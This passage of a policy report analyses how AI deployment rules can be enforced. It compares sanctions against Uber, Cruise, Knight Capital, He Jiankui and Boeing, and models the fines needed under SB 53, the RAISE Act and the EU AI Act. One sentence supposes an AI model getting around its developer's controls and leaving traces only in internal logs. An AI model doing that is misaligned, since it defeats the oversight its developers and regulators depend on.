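Just culture protects the individual without excusing the practice. If everyone skips the review, the company has to find out why and correct it, and the managers who tolerated the habit bear more responsibility than the engineer who copied it. European aviation law also excludes gross negligence, wilful violations and destructive acts from this protection.

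A second objection is that management usually decides which kind of conduct occurred. Managers may classify their own pressure to launch as a reasonable business decision and an engineer's response to it as recklessness. A panel that includes people from outside the chain of command would be fairer but slower.

An engineer who releases a model after her employer has told her not to would not be protected under any of these versions, even if she sincerely believed the model was safe. The FAA's exclusion depends on whether the person meant to break the rule, not whether she meant to cause harm. The case of the employee who made Grok's February edit is less clear. If he knew the change needed approval, he broke the rule deliberately, but if nobody had told him, it was closer to an honest error and the company's training was partly to blame.

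The company needs to hear quickly about any unapproved release, even a deliberate one. It could reduce the penalty for someone who confesses within the hour, without granting immunity, and treat concealment as a separate and more serious offence. Colleagues who report the release should have full protection, including those who helped without knowing it lacked approval. If a manager ordered the release, the engineer who carried it out should be able to show the order, and the inquiry should start with the manager.

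## What happened to those who broke deployment rules in other fields?

A company can punish an engineer who releases something without approval, but if the company itself breaks the rules, the punishment has to come from outside. AI regulators have had little time to impose any. Authorities in other fields have more experience, and the records of courts, regulators and accident investigators describe how they dealt with two self-driving car companies, a stockbroker, a geneticist and an aircraft manufacturer.

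These five cases are famous because something went badly wrong and somebody found out. They leave out companies that obeyed the rules for fear of a penalty, and companies that broke them without getting caught. For instance, 20 companies held permits to test self-driving cars in California when Uber refused to apply for one, and hardly anybody has written about why they complied. We can therefore use the famous cases to see how quickly a sanction came, what the offender lost and whether the conduct stopped as a result, but not to judge whether sanctions deter.

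### Uber in San Francisco and Tempe

From 2014, California required a company to get a permit from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) before testing self-driving cars on public roads. The company had to train its test drivers, show that it could pay for any damage, and report every collision and every time the technology had to be switched off for safety. The permit cost $150, according to DW.

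On 14 December 2016 the ride-hailing company Uber began carrying passengers in self-driving Volvos in San Francisco without a permit. California law defined an autonomous vehicle as one that could drive without a person's active control or monitoring. Fortune (2016) reports that Anthony Levandowski, who ran the program, argued that the law didn't apply to Uber's cars because they did need monitoring. But the companies with permits used test drivers too, so on his reading hardly anyone would have needed a permit. Uber also stood to gain from operating without one. Thanawala (2016), in *Uber pulls self-driving cars from California roads*, notes that permit holders' reports of crashes and driver takeovers were public.

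The DMV easily detected the breach because Uber had announced it. Quartz's *California’s DMV says Uber “must cease” operating its self-driving cars* (2016) reprints a letter sent the same day, in which the department called the service illegal and threatened to go to court. Uber kept driving, but a week later the DMV moved to revoke the registrations of all 16 cars, and Uber took them off the road. The DMV imposed no fine and invited Uber to apply for a permit. Uber said it didn't plan to apply, but it got a permit the following March.

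Uber trucked the cars to Arizona the next morning, according to *Uber's Self-Driving Cars Are Headed to This State* (Kokalitcheva, 2016). The Arizona Department of Transportation's *Statement on Uber relocating self-driving vehicle testing to Arizona* (2016) presented the lack of special permit requirements as part of the state's appeal. California's sanction worked within a week, but only inside the state.

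Fifteen months later, on 18 March 2018, one of Uber's test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never correctly identified her as a pedestrian. Uber had switched off the Volvo's built-in emergency braking and had designed its own system not to brake hard when a crash was unavoidable, so it relied on the operator in the driver's seat, who was looking at her phone.

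The NTSB gave her inattention as the probable cause, but it also blamed Uber's poor safety culture. Uber had originally put two people in each car, but in autumn 2017 it removed the second, which let it run more cars. In the terms of the unilateralist's curse, this left each car with only one judge. Uber also had cameras that could show whether operators were watching the road, but it rarely checked the footage.

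Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash, and Arizona suspended its testing a week later. A prosecutor found "no basis for criminal liability" on the company's part (Fortune, 2019). The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023, more than five years after the crash, and received three years' supervised probation. Her lawyer argued that a crash was inevitable once Uber had left her alone in the car (NHPR, *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment*, 2023), but the people who made that decision faced no charges.

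When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each car again, monitored their attention with a camera, and kept to 25 miles an hour on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh. Any employee could now ask for testing to stop. By then Pennsylvania had written guidance for such tests, and its officials told the NTSB that the Tempe crash had significantly influenced it. Arizona had made no changes by November 2019, so any other company could test there as Uber had.

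California's permit might have saved Herzberg's life, since the DMV could have asked how Uber supervised its operators. But California also allowed a single operator, and Uber did train its operators. The NTSB noted that no comprehensive study had examined whether state rules like California's make testing safer.

An AI developer could copy Uber's legal argument by calling a release a test. Moving to another state would help the developer less than it helped Uber, because SB 53 would probably still apply if it offered a chatbot to Californians. But the DMV could stop Uber because its cars were registered, and frontier models are not.

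### Cruise's account of a crash

By 2023 California also issued permits to carry the public in driverless cars. Cruise, owned by General Motors, had one. The DMV could suspend it if the cars were unsafe or if the company misrepresented safety information.

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman, and the impact threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car ran over her and stopped. Then, because it hadn't detected her underneath, it tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

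According to the California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023), Cruise met with the department the following day and showed it a video that ended when the car first stopped. Cruise didn't mention the dragging. The DMV learned of it from another government agency, asked for the rest of the footage and received it on 13 October.

Cruise's dealings with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car-safety regulator, were more muddled. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, employees tried to play a video showing the dragging in an online meeting, but technical problems kept that part from playing. Cruise sent NHTSA the complete video the same day, but its written report that afternoon left out the dragging, as did another eight days later. The technical problems in the meeting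 hardly excuse those omissions. NHTSA's *Consent Order* dates the first written report that mentioned the dragging to 3 November, a month after the crash.

On 24 October, 22 days after the crash, the California DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and public service. *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (California DMV, 2023) set no end date. Cruise had to prove it had corrected the problems. Asking for a hearing would not delay the suspension, and the police could impound any car Cruise ran in the meantime. Hull and Welch (2023) reported in *GM’s Cruise grounds its entire fleet of driverless vehicles* that Cruise had grounded its driverless cars nationwide within days. The company later recalled all 950 of its cars to update their software, according to Newsday.

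The fines against Cruise came later and totaled about $2.1 million. California's utilities commission fined the company $112,500, according to Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash*. NHTSA fined it $1.5 million in September 2024. In November, Cruise admitted submitting a false record and paid $500,000 under a deferred prosecution agreement, in which prosecutors file a charge but don't pursue it if the company keeps its promises.

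The employees whom Cruise identified as responsible had left by then. For at least two years, Cruise also had to report to NHTSA every 90 days on its operations, software updates and traffic violations. Each report had to include the safety benchmarks that would lead Cruise to expand or reduce its service, and its performance against them. An AI safety framework contains similar thresholds, but no American regulator regularly sees a developer's scores against them.

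Cruise never resumed its driverless service in California. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on it. GM cited growing competition and the time and money the business still needed. The suspension probably led GM to stop sooner, but we can't tell whether Cruise would have survived without it.

The Cruise case is a fairly good comparison for an AI company that leaves something out of an incident report, but the AI company would be harder to catch. A crash on a city street leaves an injured person, police records and witnesses, while an AI model that gets around its developer's controls may leave evidence only in the developer's own logs.

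### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Since 2011, the Securities and Exchange Commission's (SEC) Market Access Rule has required brokers with direct access to stock exchanges to have controls that block erroneous orders and limit how much money the brokers can risk. Each broker's chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply.

Knight Capital was one of the largest traders of American shares. In late July 2012 it was installing new code on eight servers to take part in a New York Stock Exchange program starting on 1 August. According to the SEC's order of October 2013, a technician failed to copy the code to one server. That server still held an old function that Knight hadn't used since 2003, and the new code reused the signal that had once switched the old function on. No second technician checked the installation, and Knight had no written procedure requiring such a check.

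When the market opened on 1 August, the eighth server began sending orders without tracking how many had already been filled. In about 45 minutes it turned 212 small customer orders into more than four million trades, and Knight lost over $460 million. Before the market opened, Knight's systems had sent staff 97 automatic emails that mentioned the error, but the firm didn't treat such messages as alerts and nobody acted on them. Once trading began, staff made the problem worse by removing the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which activated the old function on those too.

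Within minutes, everyone in the market could see that something was wrong. The SEC took another 14 months to investigate and reach a settlement, in which Knight paid a $12 million fine for breaking the Market Access Rule. It was the SEC's first case under the rule. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings. It had to hire an independent consultant to review its controls, but kept its licence to trade.

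The fine equaled little more than a minute of Knight's losses, which had averaged about $10 million a minute. Investors rescued the firm with $400 million within a week of the losses, and a rival, Getco, took it over the following year. In 2014 the SEC adopted stricter rules on testing and changing critical computer systems, but they apply to exchanges and clearing houses, and generally not to brokers like Knight.

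Knight's mistake is the closest of the five to an engineer changing a live chatbot without a second approver. It resulted from a technician's slip and the lack of a procedure that would have cost very little. Starting the rollout on one server with a strict trading limit would probably have contained it. No regulator could have stepped in within 45 minutes, so only controls already in the software could have helped.

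The comparison fails because Knight bore most of the $460 million loss itself, which gave it a strong reason to prevent the mistake even without a fine. An AI developer whose model helps someone attack a hospital may lose very little unless a court or regulator makes it pay.

### He Jiankui's gene-edited babies

In 2003 China's health ministry issued technical rules that prohibited fertility clinics from genetically manipulating human embryos for reproduction, but the rules themselves carried no criminal penalty. At an international summit in 2015, scientists generally agreed that it would be irresponsible to go ahead with this before they had settled the safety questions and society had reached a broad consensus.

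He Jiankui, a biophysicist at a university in Shenzhen, went ahead anyway. He recruited couples in which the man had HIV and edited their embryos with CRISPR, a tool for cutting DNA at a chosen place, to try to make the children resistant to the virus. Chinese investigators found that he had forged an ethics approval and had other people take blood tests in the volunteers' place. Twin girls were born in 2018 and a third child in 2019.

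This looks like a nearly pure case of the unilateralist's curse. Many laboratories had the tools, almost all held back, and the exception was a scientist who seems to have sincerely believed he was helping. Such couples already had safer ways to avoid infecting a child.

Several people outside his team knew. The Associated Press later found that Craig Mello, an American Nobel laureate who advised He's company, learned of the pregnancy in April 2018 and objected by email, but Mello didn't make it public. The authorities apparently learned of the births from the press. On 25 November the journalist Antonio Regalado reported in *MIT Technology Review* that he had found the project in China's clinical trial registry, and He Jiankui announced the births within hours.

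China's government ordered an investigation the next day, and He's university dismissed him in January 2019. On 30 December 2019, a Shenzhen court sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan (about $430,000). Two colleagues received shorter sentences, one of them suspended. Since no law made gene editing a crime, the court convicted all three of practising medicine illegally. The authorities also banned them for life from working in assisted reproduction and from applying for public research money, according to the state news agency Xinhua.

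China then closed this legal gap with an amendment to its criminal law, in force since March 2021. Implanting a gene-edited or cloned embryo is now a crime in serious cases, with up to seven years in prison for the worst cases. The amendment came too late to apply to He, who left prison in April 2022 and soon opened a new laboratory to work on gene therapy.

It is unclear whether his punishment restrained anyone else. In June 2019, after He had lost his job but before his trial, the Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov told *Nature* that he wanted to implant edited embryos too. Rebrikov later said he would wait for official approval. Russia's health ministry had said that such work was premature, so he may have been responding to that rather than to what had happened to He.

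Prosecutors in the He case could act before any specific law existed because practising medicine without a licence was already a crime. Nobody needs a licence to train or release an AI model, so a prosecutor would have to find another offence, such as fraud. The rule He broke was also much clearer, because implanting an edited embryo was forbidden outright. Releasing a frontier model is ordinary business, so the authorities would have to show what made a particular release reckless.

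### Boeing and the 737 MAX

An American airliner needs a certificate from the FAA, and a group within the agency decides how much training pilots need to fly it. The FAA relies heavily on what the manufacturer tells it, and conspiring to defraud the agency is a crime.

Boeing wanted pilots of older 737s to switch to its new 737 MAX after a short computer course, without expensive time in a simulator. According to a congressional investigation, it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane if simulator training proved necessary. The MAX had new software, called MCAS, that could push the nose down automatically.

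Boeing admitted in its 2021 settlement with the Justice Department that two of its technical pilots learned in November 2016 that MCAS could operate at much lower speeds than the FAA's training group believed, and that they didn't tell the group. The group left MCAS out of its final report on training, so pilots' manuals didn't mention it.

The FAA group found out only after a MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018. Another crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019, and the two crashes killed 346 people. In both, a faulty sensor had led MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. The FAA grounded the MAX three days after the second crash, later than most other countries, and kept it grounded for 20 months while Boeing corrected the software.

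In January 2021 prosecutors charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States but agreed to defer the case for three years. Boeing agreed to pay about $2.5 billion: $1.77 billion to compensate airlines, $500 million to the victims' families and only $243.6 million as a criminal penalty. Prosecutors also charged one of the two pilots, Mark Forkner. A jury acquitted him in 2022, after his lawyers argued that Boeing was using him as a scapegoat.

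The settlement also required Boeing to improve its compliance program. In January 2024, two days before the settlement's three-year term ended, a panel blew out of a MAX in flight because workers hadn't put back the bolts that held it. In May, the Justice Department decided that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to run an effective program against fraud. Boeing agreed to plead guilty, but Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the deal, partly because it limited the court's role in overseeing an outside monitor.

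The department then changed course and agreed in May 2025 to drop the charge if Boeing paid or invested another $1.1 billion, including a second penalty of $243.6 million, and hired a compliance consultant instead of a monitor. When O'Connor dismissed the case that November, nearly seven years after the Ethiopian crash, nobody had been convicted. He wrote that the agreement didn't secure the accountability that public safety required, but that he had no authority to refuse.

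Congress changed the system more than the prosecution did. A law passed in December 2020 requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about systems like MCAS. It also protects company engineers who do certification work for the agency from pressure by their managers. The FAA stopped letting Boeing issue the final safety certificate for each new MAX. After the panel blew out, it also limited how many Boeing could build each month.

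AI regulators depend on developers for information at least as much as the FAA depended on Boeing, so they could be misled in the same way, but they could do less about it afterwards. Airlines can't lawfully fly an aircraft that the FAA has grounded, and nobody can hide one. If a company has published a model's weights, people all over the world may have copies, and no regulator can stop them all from using those copies.

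### Losing research money

Governments can also punish dangerous work by refusing to fund it. On 5 May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*, which concerns "dangerous gain-of-function research". The term means experiments that could make a germ or toxin significantly more harmful to the public, for example by helping it spread.

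The order ended federal funding for such research in countries of concern, such as China, and in other countries without adequate oversight. It paused federally funded work in the United States until the White House could write a new policy. Grant terms must say that anyone who breaks the rules can immediately lose current federal funding and be barred from federal life-science grants for up to five years. The government can also treat a researcher's violation as a violation by her institution.

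That last provision gives a university a strong reason to supervise its scientists, including any laboratory head who wants to run a risky experiment on her own judgement. A university that receives $200 million a year in these grants would lose up to $1 billion if the whole institution were banned for five years.

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, told scientists to identify any affected projects by 30 June 2025. *Nature* reported that summer that the agency had moved to suspend dozens of studies. But the White House missed its own September deadline for the new policy. Scientists had to decide whether their work was "dangerous" under a broad definition, with their institution's funding at risk, so some probably gave up harmless projects to be safe.

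American officials had already used this kind of sanction against EcoHealth Alliance, a non-profit that studied bat viruses with a laboratory in Wuhan. EcoHealth submitted a report on one of its grants in August 2021, almost two years late. The government suspended its funding in May 2024. In January 2025, well over three years after the report arrived, the government barred EcoHealth from federal money for five years.

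A funding ban can only restrain someone who needs the money. The 2025 order called for officials to develop a strategy on research without federal funding, because the grant conditions don't apply to it. In AI, a similar ban might restrain a university laboratory, but the largest developers get their money from investors and customers. Governments do buy AI services, so excluding a developer from contracts would cost it some money, though much less than a ban would cost most biology departments.

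### Fines compared with lost permission

| Case | Fines and criminal penalties | Permission lost | How long it took |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uber, San Francisco | None | Registrations of 16 cars | 7 days |
| Uber, Tempe | None for the company; probation for the operator | Testing in Arizona | 8 days for the ban; over 5 years for the sentence |
| Cruise | About $2.1 million | Driverless permits in California | 22 days for the suspension; up to 13 months for the fines |
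| Knight Capital | $12 million | None | 14 months |
| He Jiankui | 3 years in prison and about $430,000 | Work in assisted reproduction and public research money, for life | 13 months from discovery |
| Boeing | $243.6 million in 2021; the same again under the 2025 agreement | MAX grounded for 20 months | 3 days after the second crash for the grounding; 22 months for the first penalty |

In these cases, authorities withdrew permission within days or weeks, while fines took about a year or more, partly because withdrawing permission required less proof. The DMV could suspend Cruise on its own assessment and leave the company to show that it was safe, whereas a prosecutor has to prove that a crime took place.

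Losing permission to operate also cost far more than being fined. In January 2020 Boeing estimated that the grounding would cost it more than $18 billion, over 70 times its 2021 criminal penalty. Fines are usually capped, but the cost of a suspension rises with the value of the activity. A developer earning $10 billion a year from one model would lose about $190 million in revenue if the model were suspended for a week. California's maximum penalty of $1 million for breaking a safety framework would equal about 53 minutes of the model's sales.

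But a sanction this severe may be hard to use. Grounding the MAX disrupted airlines and passengers who had done nothing wrong, and the FAA hesitated while other countries acted. Businesses and hospitals that rely on an AI model would also suffer if a regulator switched it off. Regulators could reduce this problem with smaller steps, such as barring new customers, disabling one dangerous capability or requiring the company to restore an earlier version.

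None of these penalties would have prevented the first harm. Every suspension except the one in San Francisco followed an injury or a death. There the DMV could act before a crash, and without proving that Uber's cars were dangerous, because operating without a permit was itself the breach.

### When there is no permit to withdraw

Researchers disagree about how much AI law can borrow from older industries. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) describes one group who think companies can transfer existing controls with only minor changes. Others have found that methods for finding hazards in aircraft and medical devices also work on machine-learning systems, but only if someone keeps monitoring the systems after release. A third group, which includes Kierans and colleagues, would choose a different legal tool for each kind of harm. The five cases fit this last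 view best, since the action that stopped Uber's cars in a week would not have helped with Knight's server.

The most effective sanction in these cases, suspending permission to operate, is mostly unavailable for frontier AI. California can't suspend a developer's right to release models, because the developer never needed permission. Its Attorney General can seek a penalty under SB 53 or an order against the company under more general laws, but he has to persuade a court first. New York's disclosure statement is slightly closer to a permit, but the law doesn't provide for withdrawing it when a model is unsafe. The European Commission's power to restrict or recall a model is the nearest equivalent to a grounding.

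A legislature could create a permit that companies receive automatically and lose only for specified misconduct, such as hiding an incident or releasing a model without the promised tests. This would avoid the delay of advance approval, and the DMV could have taken all the same actions against Cruise under such a permit. However, it would not address a developer that followed its own weak framework.

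Such a permit would work best for models that a company runs on its own computers and offers over the internet, because the company can switch them off. It would be much less effective for models used internally. Kierans and colleagues warn that companies may use their most advanced systems internally for long periods without regulators seeing them. By contrast, the DMV knew Uber's cars were on the road because Uber had invited the public to ride in them.

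## Do penalties deter, and how large would they have to be?

Regulators mostly can't suspend a frontier developer's permission to operate, so they depend heavily on fines. But a company may break a rule if it expects to make more money by doing so than it would lose in fines.

### Comparing the penalty with the gain

The economist Gary Becker gave the standard account of this choice in *Crime and Punishment* (1968). Suppose a company gains G by breaking a rule, and with probability p the authorities catch it and impose a penalty F. The expected penalty is p multiplied by F. A company that cares only about profit, and is neutral about risk, will obey the rule when

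pF > G.

Suppose a developer with annual turnover of $20 billion could gain $500 million by skipping a promised safety review and releasing its model a month early. If it sees a 50% chance of punishment, the penalty must be more than $1 billion, or 5% of its turnover, to deter it.

California's maximum penalty of $1 million for a violation gives an expected penalty of $500,000, a thousandth of the gain. The European Union can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its turnover. For this developer, that would be $600 million. The expected penalty would then be $300 million, which is large but still too small to deter it.

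A higher chance of punishment reduces the penalty needed.

| Chance of punishment | Penalty needed to cancel a $500 million gain | Share of $20 billion turnover |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | $556 million | 2.8% |
| 50% | $1 billion | 5% |
| 33% | $1.5 billion | 7.5% |
| 10% | $5 billion | 25% |

The 33% row roughly matches the estimated share of corporate frauds that come to light. The EU's 3% fine would deter this developer only if the chance of punishment (p) were above 83%. To punish the developer, the authorities must both discover the breach and win the case. If they have a 70% chance of discovering it and then a 70% chance of winning in court, p is 49%.

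These figures probably overstate how much the laws deter, because they assume that the authorities always impose the maximum penalty. They also ignore delay. If the company could earn 10% a year on its money, a $600 million fine paid two years later would cost it the equivalent of only about $496 million today.

The gain could also be much larger in a race. If releasing first raised the developer's chance of winning a $20 billion market by ten percentage points, the expected gain would be $2 billion. With a 50% chance of punishment, the penalty would have to exceed $4 billion to deter the release.

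A developer that sincerely overestimates its model's safety will underestimate the fine it should expect. Suppose the model has a 10% chance of causing an accident that would bring a $5 billion fine, but the developer puts the chance at 1%. The expected fine is $500 million, but the developer would calculate only $50 million. A fine for skipping the review avoids this problem because it applies whether or not an accident happens.

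### The maximum fines

New York originally planned larger fines than California. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, a first violation could originally have cost a developer up to $10 million and each later one up to $30 million, but the amendment cut both maximums by 90%, to $1 million and $3 million. The original text, in Counsel Stack's *New York § 1422 (Violations)* (2026), also let the attorney general seek an injunction, a court order requiring or forbidding an action. The current text, the New York State Senate's *Section 1427* (2026), mentions only fines. It leaves a developer free to argue that someone else was responsible for any harm.

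Latham & Watkins gives the same $1 million and $3 million maximums for Illinois. An earlier version of the law, the Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315*, also made a missed audit a violation.

New York's act and the earlier Illinois version expressly give victims no right to sue under them. Only each state's attorney general can seek these fines, so the chance of punishment depends heavily on that office's staff and priorities.

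The European Commission's *Article 101* allows fines on model providers only for intentional or negligent breaches. A provider that took reasonable care but still broke the rules could argue that its breach was neither. The Commission must also take into account any commitments the provider made under a code of practice.

The AI Act has separate fines for AI systems, the products that companies build with models. Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER XII* reproduces the two higher maximum fines, and Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* lists the lowest, for misleading the authorities. The last column of this table applies each maximum to the imaginary developer, assuming a 50% chance of punishment.

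| Law | Breach | Maximum fine | Expected fine in the example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California SB 53 | Breaking one's own framework, missing documents, false statements, unreported incidents | $1 million per violation | $0.5 million |
| New York RAISE Act | The same | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $0.5 million, then $1.5 million |
| Illinois SB 315 | The same, plus missed audits | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $0.5 million, then $1.5 million |
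| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Breaking the rules for model providers | 3% of turnover or €15 million | $300 million |
| EU AI Act, AI systems | Breaking duties such as those for high-risk systems | 3% of turnover or €15 million | $300 million |
| EU AI Act, AI systems | Banned practices | 7% of turnover or €35 million | $700 million |
| EU AI Act, AI systems | Giving authorities misleading information | 1% of turnover or €7.5 million | $100 million |

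In the EU rows, the higher of the two amounts applies, but smaller companies can get the lower one for breaches involving AI systems.

Only the fine for banned practices is large enough to deter the hypothetical developer. But it doesn't apply to releasing a dangerous general-purpose model, because the bans cover only specific uses, such as making sexual images of real people without their consent. With a 50% chance of punishment, a fine of 3% of annual turnover deters a breach only if the gain is below 1.5% of turnover, or about five and a half days' sales.

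### Who faces the EU's daily payments?

The European Union's 2026 amendment also introduced daily payments to pressure companies into obeying orders. The AI Office can charge a company up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day that it refuses an inspection, withholds information it has been ordered to provide, or fails to correct a breach.

Summaries differ on which companies could have to pay. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an unofficial guide, links the new enforcement powers to providers of general-purpose models. The regulation itself applies the payments to two groups of AI systems: those that a company builds on its own general-purpose model or one from the same corporate group, and those that are, or form part of, a very large online platform or search engine. The first group excludes some systems that other authorities supervise, including those in regulated products, critical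 infrastructure and courts.

A company that makes both a model and a chatbot could therefore face daily payments over the chatbot, but apparently not over the model alone. Article 101 mentions a "periodic penalty payment" in its rules for setting the amount of a fine, but doesn't set a rate for one or clearly authorise it. A separate company that uses the chatbot in its work stays under national supervision.

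For the imaginary developer, the maximum daily payment would be about $2.7 million. If a month's head start is worth $500 million, each day of it is worth about $16.7 million, so the daily payment alone wouldn't make the company withdraw its product. The payments would take 219 days to reach 3% of turnover. Daily payments are probably more useful for making a company hand over documents, since it usually has less to gain from withholding them than from keeping a product on the market.

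The amendment also lets the AI Office impose the 3% fine on these companies for breaking any applicable provision of the Act. That seems to include the duty to support AI literacy, which isn't on the Act's ordinary list of duties that carry fines. A company that didn't train the staff running its own chatbot could then face a much larger fine than a bank that didn't train its staff to use one.

### Reputation, court orders and repeated violations

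A company that breaks a rule may also lose customers, investors or staff. With a 50% chance of punishment, the imaginary developer would be deterred in California if getting caught cost it at least $999 million in lost business on top of the fine. In the EU, $400 million (2% of its annual sales) on top of the fine would be enough. Losses that large are possible, but they depend on customers caring about the breach. Customers tend to leave a company that has cheated them, but they may not leave over a dangerous model, because it may mainly harm people who have never used it.

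An injunction can reduce the developer's gain. If a court ordered the model withdrawn after ten days of a 30-day head start, the developer would keep about $167 million of the $500 million. With a 50% chance of such an order, the expected gain falls to $333 million, only slightly more than the expected EU fine of $300 million. But the court would have to act within ten days, and California would have to seek the order under laws other than SB 53.

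Prosecutors can also allege several violations. Suppose the developer skips the review, publishes a deficient release report, misleads the public about it and then fails to report an incident. If each counts as one violation in each of the three states, the maximum fines are $4 million in California and $10 million each in New York and Illinois. The expected total is $12 million, or 2.4% of the gain.

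California's penalty section has no rule for counting violations. If a court counted each day or each user separately, the total could be far higher, but the court would have to count more than 1,000 violations for the fines alone to deter the developer.

### Fines on paper mills

Companies may not respond to penalties the way Becker's formula predicts. Some of the best evidence comes from water pollution. *Regulator reputation, enforcement, and environmental compliance* (Shimshack and Ward, 2005) studied 217 large American pulp, paper and cardboard mills from 1988 to 1996. The mills had to report every month how much of two common pollutants they discharged, and inspectors visited each mill about once a year. In an average month, just over 2% of mills were in violation.

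After a regulator fined a mill, the violation rate across its state fell by about two-thirds over the next year. Other mills in the state improved almost as much as the fined mill. The fines therefore had a large general deterrent effect (on companies that see another company punished) but only a small additional specific deterrent effect (on the punished company).

Shimshack and Ward attribute this to the regulator's reputation. Mill operators don't know how likely a fine is or how large it would be, so they learn from what happens to neighbouring mills. Formal warnings and orders without a fine had no detectable effect, and an additional fine reduced violations much more than an additional inspection did.

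The mills reported their own discharges, so some might have responded to a fine by lying instead of polluting less. Shimshack and Ward checked whether mills reported more violations when an inspector was present, and found no significant difference. Employees could also go to prison for deliberate misreporting. A harder problem is that regulators chose when to issue fines, so a fine might have coincided with other pressure on mills in the state. This makes the estimate less secure than one from an experiment.

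If general deterrence is this strong, measuring only what happens to the fined company could be misleading. For example, if a fine made every mill in a state cut its violations by two-thirds, a researcher who compared the fined mill with its neighbours would see no difference and might conclude that the fine had failed.

Shimshack and Ward's later paper, *Enforcement and over-compliance*, found that many mills already within their limits reduced their discharges further when regulators fined other mills, perhaps to gain a larger margin of safety. An AI developer that saw a rival fined for skipping a test might similarly add tests of its own. But unlike a mill, which can't change its legal limit, the developer might instead delete the promise to run that test from its framework.

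### Inspections and publicity

The evidence from workplace safety is also fairly favorable, although the effects are smaller. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 randomly inspected workplaces in California with 409 similar ones. Injury rates fell by 9.4% more at the inspected workplaces (95% confidence interval 2.1% to 17.7%). The cost of injuries fell by 26%, with no sign that employers cut jobs or lost sales.

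The agency chose workplaces to inspect at random, but the researchers had to choose the comparison workplaces themselves because they didn't have the list from which the agency had drawn its sample. The review in the US Department of Labor's *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* describes this limitation and rates the evidence as moderate. Injuries in the two groups had followed similar trends before the inspections, which makes the result more believable.

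Levine and colleagues measured the combined effect of an inspection and any penalty that followed. In a 2016 review of studies of workplace enforcement, Emile Tompa and colleagues found strong evidence that inspections with penalties reduced injuries, while inspections without penalties seemed to do little. This fits the results from the paper mills.

Schubert, Bolm-Audorff and colleagues pooled European and North American studies in *Scoping review on the effect of labour inspections on occupational health* (2026). Inspected workplaces had a 25% lower risk of injury than uninspected ones, with an interval from 3% to 43%. Their risk of breaking safety rules was 32% lower, but that estimate was just compatible with no effect. Results for compensation claims were mixed.

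Regulators can also publicize violations, which costs them very little. In 2009 the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) began issuing press releases about workplaces whose penalties passed a cutoff, usually $40,000 or $45,000 depending on the region. *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson 2020) used this cutoff as a natural experiment. Employers fined just above and just below the cutoff are probably similar, but only those above it get a press release, so a later difference between them is probably due to the publicity.

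According to the American Economic Association's *Regulation by shaming* (2020), a press release led to 73% fewer violations at similar workplaces within about three miles. OSHA would have needed 210 inspections to get the same improvement. But workplaces improved only in areas with strong unions, probably because workers needed some bargaining power to use the bad publicity to demand safer conditions.

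Few AI researchers belong to unions, but they are expensive to replace and rival companies are eager to hire many of them, so their employers may have to listen to them. Press releases might add less in AI than they did for local workplaces, because journalists already follow the largest developers closely. They would help most with breaches that nobody outside the company has heard about. California keeps its incident reports confidential, whereas the EU's AI Office must publish its decisions on violations by the companies it supervises, including the companies' names and the penalties.

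The evidence on corporate crime more generally is weaker. A 2014 systematic review by Sally Simpson and colleagues for the Campbell Collaboration, a research network, found little consistent evidence that punishment alone deterred companies. Results were more promising where regulators combined approaches such as inspections, advice and sanctions. Some of the studies looked only at companies that regulators had punished, so they may have missed the deterrent effect on others. Still, fraud, price-fixing and many possible breaches by AI developers are easier to hide than a pipe's monthly discharge.

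### When a fine becomes a price

A small fine can make conduct worse. Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini showed this in *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), a study of ten Israeli day-care centres. Six began fining parents ten shekels, about $3, for collecting their children more than ten minutes late. The number of late parents roughly doubled at those centres and stayed high after they dropped the fine.

Parents may have felt guilty about keeping a teacher waiting, then come to see the fine as payment for her time. Or they may have feared something worse, such as losing their child's place, and learned that being late would cost them only ten shekels. In either case, the fine replaced a stronger deterrent.

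A $1 million fine might do the same to a developer's managers, replacing a vague worry about breaking a public safety promise with a figure they can budget for. But this is one small study of parents, and a state lawsuit is a much stronger sign of disapproval than a day-care charge. Managers are probably most likely to treat a fine as a price if regulators settle cases quickly and quietly and let the company continue. A fine is less like a price if it comes with an order to stop and rises steeply for repeat violations. New York and Illinois triple the maximum fine for later violations, but the resulting $3 million is still small for these companies.

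Some economists would accept a fine that works as a price, provided it reflected the expected harm. A company would then break the rule only when its gain exceeded the harm to everyone else. This makes sense for a factory whose pollution does a known amount of damage, but nobody can estimate with much confidence the harm a new AI model might do.

### Larger fines can encourage concealment

Raising fines can also reduce the chance of punishment, because companies have more to lose by reporting their own breaches. Regulators can partly avoid this by setting lower fines for self-reported breaches. Shimshack and Ward cite a theoretical result by Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell that regulators can do this without materially weakening deterrence.

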